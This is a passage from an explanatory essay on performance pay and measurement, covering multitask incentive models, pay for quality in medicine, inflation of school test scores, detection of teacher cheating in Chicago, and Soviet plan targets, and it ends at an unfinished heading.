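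The meta-analysis expresses effects as partial correlations, which describe how closely performance follows pay when other factors are held constant, so its numbers are not directly comparable with a 20% gain. The results still conflict, though, because the correlation between piece rates and trees planted in Shearer's raw figures works out at about 0.4, which is far from negligible. The tree planters look like a real exception, and a plausible reason is that the piece rate was their whole pay for a simple task that they largely controlled. An average over grades, donations, games and jobs is a poor guide to tree planting, but an employer in another line of work should not expect a 20% gain.

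IZA World of Labor's *Performance-related pay and productivity* is more favourable, and lists lower absenteeism and a sizeable effect on company performance among the benefits. But companies choose their own pay schemes, and those with the most to gain are the most likely to adopt performance pay. Comparisons between companies therefore tend to exaggerate what it would do for the others.

### Risk and the strength of incentives

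According to the formula, the best share falls as luck matters more. Economists have had little success finding this pattern in real contracts. Lazear and Oyer call the evidence "decidedly mixed", and Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*, concludes that uncertainty and incentives tend, if anything, to rise together.

His explanation is delegation. A company knows what a night guard should be doing and can check that he is doing it, so it pays him a wage. A company entering a foreign market does not know which customers its salesperson should visit, so it lets her decide and pays her a commission to give her a reason to decide well. Sales in a new market are also harder to predict, so the riskier job carries the stronger incentive. The one-task model leaves this out because its company can never observe effort, and so cannot choose between checking the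 work and paying for the result.

Sorting could produce the same pattern without delegation, if the people who mind risk least take the riskiest jobs. Suppose a steady job has s² = 1 and goes to someone with r = 3, while a volatile job has s² = 3 and goes to someone with r = 1/3. With c = 1, the best share is 1/4 in the steady job and 1/2 in the volatile one. Both contracts obey the formula, but a researcher who observes only s² and b would see the share rise with risk, the opposite of what the formula seems to predict.

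A laboratory experiment can hold such differences fixed. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González had participants act as principals and agents, and made the link between effort and output noisier for some of them. As the theory recommends, the principals facing more noise shifted from performance pay to fixed pay. But their agents produced substantially more, although the model predicts that a smaller performance share reduces effort and that extra fixed pay has no effect.

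Risk, then, is probably not the main reason so few people live on piece rates. Lazear and Shaw (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, stress the cost of measuring output, which is lower for a salesperson than for a nurse. In a pay survey they cite, bonuses made up over 40% of salespeople's earnings, while the median nurse's bonus was under 2%. Piecework has also become rarer in factories, where output is fairly easy to count. According to IZA World of Labor's *The rise and fall of piecework*, the share of skilled and semi-skilled manual workers in British engineering firms who were on piecework rose from 54% in 1926 to a peak of 74% in 1942. One explanation for the later decline, which Lazear and Oyer report from the economist Robert Gibbons, is the ratchet effect. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from models concerned only with pay for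 performance to ones in which employees have several tasks and firms rely heavily on instruments other than money.

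## Effort that moves to what is measured

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and an employer can usually measure only some of them. The one-task model leaves this out, so a strong incentive never draws the agent away from other useful work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) lets the agent divide her attention between tasks. The best contract may then include no incentive pay, even if the employer has an accurate measure and workers respond strongly to money.

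### When tasks compete for attention

Suppose a helpline adviser answers calls and writes notes on difficult faults for her colleagues. The company can count calls but cannot measure how useful the notes are. How tired she gets depends only on her total hours of concentrated work. She would be bored doing nothing, so she is content to do six such hours a shift on a flat wage, and only the hours after that are a burden. Since she does not mind how she divides the six hours, she does what the company asks and spends five on calls and one on notes.

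Now the company adds a penny for each closed call. An hour on calls earns her a few pence more than an hour on notes and is no more tiring, so she stops writing notes and spends slightly more than six hours on calls. If the helpline cannot work without notes, the bonus leaves the company worse off, and raising it to two pence will not bring the notes back. Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to prove that a flat wage can be the best contract, even if the agent does not mind risk.

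In economics, the equal compensation principle applies when an employer wants an agent to work on two tasks but cannot see how she divides her attention. An extra hour must then earn her the same on both, or she will do only the one that pays more. An extra hour on a task nobody can measure earns nothing, so an extra hour on the other task must earn nothing either.

Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners so rarely write penalties for late completion into contracts with builders, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder with a deadline bonus would save time on careful work, which a homeowner cannot easily check. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often do include such clauses. (They mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would make a deadline void.)

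A penny has such a drastic effect only because the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the adviser. Suppose instead that each extra unit of effort on calls leads her to cut k units from the notes, and that a unit of either is worth 1 to the company. The company then gains only 1 − k from the extra unit, and if luck plays no part, the best rate of pay for it is also 1 − k. If k is 1/2, the best rate is 1/2. If k is still 1/2 but a unit of effort on notes is worth 3, the best rate is 1 − 3/2, or minus 1/2, so the company should charge her for each unit of effort on calls. She could avoid the charge by closing fewer calls, so in practice the best rate may be zero, even with a perfectly accurate count. If writing notes makes the next call easier, k is negative and the company should pay more than 1.

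Holmström and Milgrom suggest that, besides changing the rate of pay, employers can protect work that is hard to measure by separating the jobs. One worker gets the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weak ones. Ownership can also protect this work. In American fast-food chains of the time, franchisees kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned outlets typically received no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the outlet lowers the value of her own business, whereas a manager on the same terms could raise sales by neglecting the building or harming the chain's reputation, and the company would bear the loss.

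A company can also protect poorly measured work through hiring. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that firms do best to hire managers who care more than the firm does about the poorly measured part of the job. Their own preferences keep them from neglecting it, so the firm can tie pay strongly to the rest. This would explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals often tie little pay to them but hire chief executives who believe in them. The argument is theoretical, and such companies may instead tie little pay to these goals simply because they are hard to measure.

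### A measure that points the wrong way

In 1975 Steven Kerr published the essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, writes that the one-task model "cannot even express Kerr's title", because A and B are the same in that model. George Baker worked out how much a company loses when A and B differ, and Gibbons gives a version simple enough to apply to the helpline.

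Suppose that the adviser can put effort into closing calls, which frees the line for the next customer, and into solving problems. Each unit of either adds 1 to the value the company gets. The company pays by a score that gives 3 points for a unit of effort on closing calls and 1 point for a unit on solving problems. Effort costs her half the sum of its squares, so an extra unit on either task costs her as much as she is already putting into that task. If the company pays b per point, she raises her effort on closing calls to 3b and her effort on solving problems to b. The surplus, which is the value she produces minus the cost of her effort, is then:

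4b − (9b² + b²)/2 = 4b − 5b²

| Pay per point | Effort on closing calls | Effort on solving problems | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The best rate is 0.4, which leaves a surplus of 0.8. If the company could choose her effort directly, it would ask for one unit of each, which produces a value of 2 at a cost of 1 and leaves a surplus of 1. Paying by the score can therefore achieve at most 80% of the possible surplus. At any rate above 0.8, the company would do better to pay no incentive, and at a rate of 1 the surplus is minus 1.

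The loss at a rate of 1 comes from excess effort on closing calls. The adviser puts three times too much effort into closing calls, but exactly as much into solving problems as the company would want. Gibbons points out that the tasks do not compete under this cost function, since more effort on one does not make the other harder. A bad measure can therefore do harm by drawing too much effort to one task, even when no other task is neglected. Until 1992 the American retailer Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits on the repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones.

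One can draw both the value and the score as arrows. The value arrow goes 1 unit along and 1 up, and the score arrow goes 3 along and 1 up. Call them f and g, and write f·g for the sum of the products of their matching parts, which here is 1×3 + 1×1 = 4. The surplus at any rate b is then:

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

where |g| is the length of the score arrow. This is largest when b = f·g/|g|², and it then equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). The best possible surplus, when the company chooses effort directly, is |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share that the company can attain:

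(f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the arrows. For the helpline this is 16/(2 × 10), or 0.8, and the angle is about 27 degrees. The length of the score arrow does not matter. If the company awarded 30 points and 10 instead of 3 and 1, it would simply pay 0.04 per point and end up in the same place. If the score counted only closed calls, the angle would be 45 degrees and the company could attain half of the best surplus. If the arrows were at right angles, the best incentive would be none.

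Luck adds to this loss. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes every measure by its distortion and its risk, and *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) gives a formula that combines the two. The best rate becomes f·g/(|g|² + r·s²), where, as in the one-task model, r is the agent's dislike of risk and s² is the variance of luck. If r·s² is 10, the best rate on the helpline falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the surplus from 0.8 to 0.4.

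Gibbons credits Baker with a reason, besides gaming, not to choose a measure by how closely it correlates with the goal. Closed calls and solved problems will both rise in a month with many simple faults, so they can correlate closely whatever the advisers do. A company should instead consider whether paying for the measure leads advisers to do useful things. Setting the bonus to zero does not always avoid the problem, because, as Kaarbøe and Olsen point out, agents also respond to a measure when they expect it to affect their future pay or their next job.

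### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Testing for neglect is difficult because researchers need to measure the work that the employer does not. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, used hidden inspectors to do this. They ran experiments with 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China, who did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clocks. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5% of the items and did not record who had made them, so workers risked little by being careless.

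After a baseline period, typically a day, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard, and the next day the two groups swapped. Meanwhile the inspectors checked every item and recorded who had made it. The workers did not know about the inspections or the experiment.

The bonus raised output by 16% compared with the encouraging letter, and raised the defect rate by an estimated 72%. The defect estimate uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate to include the roughly one-quarter of recorded hours in which workers made no defects. As a result, an hour that goes from no defects to one weighs heavily in the estimate. The simple average rose less, from 1.2% of all possible defects under the letter to 1.6% under the bonus, and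 that difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues report that their conclusions are qualitatively the same without the logarithm. Since defects were rare, output net of defects still rose.

The encouraging letter also raised output by about 9% over the baseline, without significantly changing the defect rate. So these workers could speed up without doing worse work, which makes it more likely that the extra defects under the bonus came from a shift in attention and not just from speed.

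The loss of quality occurred only in factories where workers normally earned a flat hourly wage. There, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by an estimated 97%. Where workers already earned piece rates, output rose by less than 4% and the defect rate did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues (2018) report the same contrast in the published version, and explain that workers on piece rates were already close to the most they could produce. Those workers may also have let quality slip when the factory first paid them by the piece, long before the experiment, which could not have detected that. The two groups also did different jobs, and the researchers did not assign the normal pay system at random.

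Other evidence suggests that neglect depends on whether anyone can see it. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories used tasks whose quality managers could observe, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to report on time. The referees became faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not fall, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

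### Paying family doctors for quality

Much of the work in medicine goes unmeasured. On 1 April 2004 Britain's National Health Service began to pay family doctors' practices under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which awarded points for meeting indicators, such as the share of patients with a given disease who had received a particular check. According to *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?*, a point was worth £75 in the first year and £125 in the second. An average practice could therefore earn up to about £41,000 in the first year and £69,000 in the second from the clinical indicators alone. The scheme raised doctors' incomes by 25%.

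The multitask model predicts that rewarded care will improve and unrewarded care will suffer. A 2025 systematic review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality of primary care*, compares recorded care with the care expected from trends before 2004. After one year, practices were carrying out more of the rewarded checks than expected. After three years, performance on simple checks was no longer consistently better than expected, and the improvement on more complex ones had shrunk somewhat. Intermediate outcomes, such as patients' blood pressure, were a little better than expected after one year and hardly better after three. The effect was smaller in practices where care had already been good, since they had little room to improve.

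The review found no strong evidence that unrewarded care had changed after one year, but some evidence of small declines by three years. The theory predicts a decline, but these were much smaller than in the example of the adviser who stops writing notes for a penny. One reason may be that the scheme brought in so much new money. In the model, one person must divide their attention between both tasks, whereas a practice with a higher income can hire a nurse to do the rewarded checks. The review cannot test this explanation, and many doctors may simply have continued to treat all their patients as they thought right.

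Practices could also raise their scores by changing which patients counted. Exception reporting let a doctor leave out patients for whom an indicator was unsuitable, or who did not respond to repeated invitations. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with diabetes and 70 of them meet the target. If it excludes ten of the others, its score rises from 70% to 78%, though no patient's health has changed. The score rises by the same amount whether those ten are frail people whom more drugs would harm or people who are merely hard to persuade. Excluding the frail patients is good medicine, since the doctor would otherwise have a financial reason to overtreat them, but excluding patients because they are hard to persuade is gaming.

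The effects of stopping payments are more informative. Scotland withdrew the scheme in 2016 while England kept it. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, used this difference to compare about 980 Scottish practices with 7,900 English ones. The 2025 review concludes that recorded quality fell across the studies of withdrawal, often by at least as much as the incentive had raised it. The size of the fall seems to depend on how many patients practices had been excluding, according to *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact on the quality of life of adult patients with diabetes?* (2025).

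All of these studies rely on what doctors recorded. A practice that loses a payment for checking patients' feet may stop checking them, or it may keep checking them but stop recording it. Stopping the checks would harm patients, while stopping only the recording would mean that part of the original improvement had been in record-keeping. Both probably happen, because doctors have less reason to keep up either the care or the records when nobody pays for them.

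In Tower Hamlets, in east London, practices could leave the national Quality and Outcomes Framework without losing money and join a local scheme meant to encourage more holistic care. Of the 36 practices, 29 left. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found a small but statistically significant drop in their results on the national indicators. A shortage of money is an unlikely cause, since the practices kept their income. Doctors may have moved their attention back to work that the national scheme did not count, reversing the shift that the multitask model describes, but the study used the national indicators and so could not measure that work.

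### Paying hospitals

In the United States, the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration paid hospitals that did well on measures of care for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Most such measures describe process, meaning whether staff carried out a recommended step, such as giving aspirin after a heart attack. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (2025) describes a later English adaptation of the scheme that used 25 process measures and only three outcome measures. Hospitals find process easier to control than survival, which depends heavily on how ill patients are when they arrive.

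Premier apparently did little for survival. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* summarises a 2009 study of the years 2000 to 2006. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the study found no evidence that the scheme significantly changed deaths within 30 days among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia, or those who had heart bypass surgery.

This result does not show that hospitals neglected other care. If they had taken staff away from something vital to complete the rewarded steps, one would expect more deaths, but the study found neither more deaths nor fewer. A more likely explanation is that the rewarded steps contribute so little to survival, or that hospitals were already carrying them out so often, that even a real improvement in them would save few lives. Neglect could still have affected patients with other conditions, whom the study did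 not cover.

A later evaluation, *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs*, did include care outside the rewarded areas. It used hospital records from 14 states for 2007 to 2016 to examine three larger schemes that the Affordable Care Act introduced. It found no consistent improvements and a mixed overall effect on quality and safety.

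## Teaching to the test

A school test covers only a small part of its subject. Fifty questions may have to represent everything a ten-year-old should know about mathematics, which works as long as teachers can't predict the questions.

Suppose a mathematics course contains 200 skills and a pupil knows 100 of them. The test draws on the same 80 skills every year. She knows 40 of those, so she scores 50%, which is also the share of the course she knows. Next year she has time to learn 20 more skills. If her teacher spreads them evenly over the course, 8 of them will be among the tested skills, and she will score 60% and know 60% of the course. If he has studied the old papers and picks all 20 from the tested 80, she will still know 60% of the course but score 75%, and the extra 15 points are score inflation.

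Real tests can be nearly as predictable. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) describes how Texas published the questions from its state test, the TAAS, after each round. The state wrote a new version every year, but the question types, wording, graphics and topics hardly changed. Some schools hired outside contractors to prepare their teachers or pupils for the test.

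Schools can raise scores in several ways. If they teach for longer or teach better, scores and knowledge rise together. If they move time between topics within a subject, as in the example, the score rises by more than the knowledge. If they move time between subjects, such as by dropping science for extra reading, the reading score may be accurate but pupils may know less science. Coaching on format teaches things that are useful only in the test. If the area question always shows a rectangle on squared paper, pupils can learn to count squares without learning to multiply.

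Schools can also change who takes the test, by placing weak pupils in special education or making them repeat a year. Studies cited in *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) found that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during official testing periods, and that some tried to feed pupils more calories on test days. Teachers can cheat by changing answers or by teaching the actual questions, as the contractors in Texarkana did.

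### Checking scores against a second test

American researchers usually check state test scores against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state. Schools gain nothing from a high score on it, and classroom teachers do not administer it. To compare tests with different scales, researchers express gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread. On most large tests, the gap between the average scores of white and black American pupils is about one standard deviation.

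Kentucky introduced a new state test, KIRIS, in the early 1990s and promised teachers money for better results. Scores rose, and *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) still reported gains in every subject several years later. But *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) had found that teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) then compared the gains with Kentucky's scores on NAEP, a national test. Between 1992 and 1994, the state's fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but did not rise on NAEP.

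Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but schools had excluded some pupils with disabilities, which put the gain in doubt. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The researcher therefore used a state test to defend the NAEP result, although NAEP was supposed to be a check on such tests.

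In Texas, fourth-grade reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998 on both the state test, TAAS, and the national test, NAEP. Klein and colleagues put the gain at 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS and 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, where the rest of the country made a similar gain. The gap between white and black pupils narrowed substantially on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP.

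Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' scores on the TAAS mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on another mathematics test. The correlation between schools' average scores was only 0.02, although averaging over pupils normally raises it. One explanation is that some schools coached more than others. Coaching that raises all of a school's scores by a similar amount preserves the ranking of its pupils but makes its average useless for judging the school, and Texas was rating schools. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 unrepresentative schools in one part of the state.

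Pupils should improve more on a test written for their state's curriculum than on a national one, because teachers are supposed to teach that curriculum. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob compared the Texas test (TAAS) and the national test question by question. He found that differences in skills and format could account for fourth-graders' larger gains on the TAAS, but not for eighth-graders'. He also found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests.

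In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon held back pupils in certain grades who scored too low on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that scores on the Iowa test rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with scores in other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils did no better on a state test that carried no such consequences. The gains seem to have come from skills specific to the Iowa test and from pupils trying harder on it. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and shifted teaching time away from science and social studies.

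State scores still rise faster than NAEP scores, though by less than they did in Texas. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, May 2026) compared the two across the United States from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years and periods in which a state had changed its test. State scores outpaced NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Earlier studies had found about 0.08, both for four states in the 1990s and for 26 states between 2003 and 2005. If a gap of 0.05 continued for ten years under an unchanged test, it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation. Since 2015, state scores have risen by an average of 0.04 every two years while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.01, so whether pupils appear to be improving depends on which test is used.

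reardon and colleagues do not try to say how much of the excess is inflation and how much is a closer match between state tests and what schools teach. They also show that NAEP is an imprecise check on any one state. It tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and since 2015 only 38% of the variation in measured two-year changes has reflected real differences between states. State scores rise too fast on average, but they are so much more precise that they track a state's true NAEP trend about as well as its own NAEP results do. A small gap in a single state over two years is therefore weak evidence of inflation, whereas the gaps in Kentucky and Texas were too large to be sampling error.

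### Catching classrooms that cheat

Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating in the Chicago schools, using every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on the Iowa test between 1993 and 2000. They relied on two signs that a teacher had corrected a class's answer sheets. The class should gain a great deal that year and very little the next, because the pupils never learned the material, and the answers should look odd.

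For the first sign, they ranked every classroom by its average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated:

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

If a class's gain ranks 0.95 this year and the same pupils' gain ranks 0.05 the next, the class scores 1.81. An excellent teacher's pupils might also reach 0.95, but they keep much of what they learned, so their next gain may be ordinary. If it ranks 0.5, the class scores 1.15.

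For the second sign, Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and other test scores to estimate how likely the pupil was to give each answer. They then looked for the block of identical answers that was least likely to arise by chance. Fifteen pupils in a weak class all getting the last five questions right would be suspicious, but ten bright pupils all getting the first five right would not, since those are usually the easiest. Three further measures capture how similar the answers in a class are overall, whether the similarity is concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils miss easy questions while getting hard ones right.

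Odd answer patterns and score jumps that later reverse can each occur in an honest classroom, so Jacob and Levitt counted how often they occurred together. Among classes with fairly normal answers, odd answers barely predicted whether scores would jump and then fall back. Among the classes with the oddest answers, such jumps became sharply more common. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in the normal range to estimate how many of these classes would have had such jumps without cheating, and attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on the cut-offs. The estimate assumes that the weak relationship would have continued in honest classrooms with the oddest answers.

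Simulations suggest that Jacob and Levitt's estimate of how many classes had cheating is probably too low. When they altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method caught the change less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2% of the classes in which they simulated an equally large gain from good teaching. The estimate also leaves out one common practice, in which nearly everyone in a class ended the test with a long run of the same letter. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so somebody had apparently filled in the blanks or told the pupils to do so.

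In spring 2002 the Chicago school system let Jacob and Levitt test their method by choosing classrooms to take another version of the exam, which specially trained staff gave under close guard. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report the results for 117 classrooms, of which 76 were under suspicion. The next year's scores did not yet exist, so they had to rely on odd answers and this year's gain. The table gives reading results in points, where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year. (The row for randomly chosen classes combines reading and mathematics.)

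| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, odd answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gains, odd answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Pupils knew that the retest did not count and may have tried less hard, but that would have lowered scores in every group. Classes with large gains and normal answers kept all of their gains. The contrast was weaker in mathematics, where the most suspicious classes still had above-average gains after the retest. Without the following year's scores, the method tends to pick out classes that really improved, so some of the suspected classes were probably false alarms. The city investigated 29 classrooms, and the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, later reported that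 the city had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

Cheating also responded to incentives. On the strictest definition, it occurred in 1.1% of cases, counting each test taken by each class as one case. For a class one standard deviation below average, probation and the end of automatic promotion each raised that figure by about half a percentage point, although the city closed no elementary school on probation in those years. Stronger classes showed no significant change. *Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes score inflation to lax test security, whatever the stakes. Chicago's security was lax, since schools received the papers a week or two early and staff tidied up the answer sheets afterwards, but that doesn't easily explain why the increase was concentrated in weak classes. Jacob and Levitt think that proper safeguards would greatly reduce such cheating at fairly low cost.

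### Pupils near the pass mark

When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, helping a pupil who is just short of the pass mark raises the rating, while helping one who is far below or safely above it does not. *Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) looked for the effects of this incentive in the scores of Chicago fifth-graders after the city's 1996 reform and after No Child Left Behind, the 2001 federal law that required states to test pupils every year and rate schools by the results. After each, scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils gained nothing, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed.

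These are changes in the rewarded scores, so inflation may account for some of the gain in the middle. Jacob and Levitt found that teachers who cheated did so most often for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, just below the norm that determined probation. The result for the weakest pupils is more secure, since inflation would raise their scores rather than lower them.

New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to finish high school, show that teachers may cheat without being rewarded for it. Teachers used to mark their own schools' papers and often re-marked those just below the pass mark. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found too few scores just below the cut-offs and too many at or just above them, and estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores close to a cut-off. The practice was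 older than the systems that rated schools by results, and the paper found little sign that those systems drove it. Teachers seem to have inflated scores mostly to help their pupils. The state restricted re-marking in 2011, New York City then moved marking out of pupils' own schools, and scores stopped bunching at the cut-offs.

Dee and colleagues also used the reforms to estimate how a raised mark affected pupils. It increased their chance of finishing high school by about 17 percentage points but reduced their chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points. Weak pupils who were about to drop out got diplomas, while stronger pupils who might have retaken the exam moved on without learning the basics properly.

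### Bonuses in Kenya and Andhra Pradesh

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised experiment in Kenya in which a charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools, with another 50 schools for comparison. Teachers could win prizes worth up to 43% of a month's salary if their school did well on the government's district exams, and a school lost points for pupils who did not sit them. Scores rose on those exams but not on others that carried no prize. Teachers came to school no more often and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The gains faded after the scheme ended.

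*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) found that after two years in Andhra Pradesh, India, pupils in schools with teacher bonuses were ahead of those in schools without them by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus, and on both questions that tested understanding and questions that resembled the textbook. Here too teachers were absent as often as before, but they reported giving more extra classes, homework and practice tests.

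The tests probably explain the difference better than the size of the rewards does. A top prize in Kenya came to 3.6% of a year's salary, and the average bonus in India was about 3%. The Kenyan exams had a familiar format that teachers could drill, whereas an independent organisation wrote and ran the Indian tests and included questions that drilling would not help with much. The payment rules also differed. Kenya's prizes went to the schools that did best or improved most, so a school with little chance of winning had little reason to try, while Indian teachers earned more for each additional point of average improvement.

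In the multitask model, tasks can help each other. The gains in science and social studies suggest that this happened in India, since a child who learns to read can follow a science lesson. But the experiments took place in different countries with different schools, and no trial has varied only the test to measure how much it mattered.

### The case for accountability

Some of the best evidence in favour of rewarding scores comes from NAEP. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared states that already held schools accountable for their scores with states that started because of the No Child Left Behind Act. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations. Eighth-grade mathematics also improved, mainly among low-achieving pupils, but fourth-grade reading did not. Coaching for state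 tests is unlikely to explain these gains, because NAEP is a different test with no rewards attached. Texas had shown a similar pattern in the 1990s, when its NAEP gains clearly exceeded the nation's only in fourth-grade mathematics.

Another RAND team had praised Texas in the same year as Klein and colleagues' report, because its pupils did better on NAEP than similar pupils elsewhere. The two reports asked different questions, though Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes them as in direct conflict. Texas pupils could be doing well by national standards while TAAS greatly exaggerated how fast they were improving.

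A test score matters mostly for what it predicts about later life. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed Texas pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. When a high school risked the state's lowest rating, its pupils' TAAS scores rose. Those pupils were also more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. Klein and colleagues distrusted this same test, so inflated scores can evidently accompany real learning.

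Schools close to a higher rating, "Recognized", responded differently. On average their pupils gained nothing in later life, and those with low scores ended up with less education and lower earnings. These schools seem to have put more of their weak pupils into special education, which took those pupils' scores out of the rating. Schools at risk of the lowest rating usually had too many failing pupils to exclude, so they had to teach them.

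## Quotas and plan targets in Soviet industry and in companies

A Soviet factory director had to meet a plan every month, and if output fell short by one percentage point, he lost a bonus usually worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary. The economist Joseph Berliner reported this in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), for which he interviewed people who had left the Soviet Union. Directors, like salespeople and executives in private companies, responded in most of the ways that the helpline's advisers might respond to a bonus.

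### Tons, numbers and roubles

Planners had to express each plan in some unit, and every unit favoured some products over others. In the best-known story about Soviet planning, a nail factory with a plan in tons makes a few enormous nails, and one with a plan in numbers makes millions of tiny ones. There is little reason to think this factory existed. The giant nail comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which a proud manager shows off his factory's entire output, a single nail hanging from a crane.

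The problem behind the joke was real. Alec Nove wrote in *The Soviet Economic System* (1977) that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously thick, glass too heavy and paper too thick because planners counted them in tons. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained in public that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could. Berliner's informants described managers who fell behind and then concentrated on whatever counted most towards the plan, neglecting other products that customers needed. These accounts show that such distortions happened, but not how much of Soviet output they affected.

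Most factories had plans in roubles. In *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison explains that planners could set physical quotas for a few products such as coal and steel, but that industry made tens of thousands of others, which could only be added up using prices. Factories could have met a plan in current roubles by charging more, so planners valued all output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27".

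Many products had not existed in 1926, so somebody had to invent a price for them, and producers pushed for high ones. Suppose a factory must produce a million roubles' worth of machines, and does so by making 1,000 at a plan price of 1,000 roubles each. If it alters the design slightly and gets a plan price of 1,250 roubles for the new model, it needs to make only 800. Harrison calls these prices "a steadily inflating balloon", though he says the planners kept the inflation within limits. The planners abolished the system in 1950 but soon brought it back with a new base year.

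Officials could also game counts of finished buildings. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) describes how officials in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 blocks of flats as complete in the last days of 1960, although the blocks had no floors, plaster, water supply or heating, and some had no roofs. More than half of that year's housing had been "finished" in December, as in the two previous years, and the city's officials collected bonuses for it.

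### Next year's target

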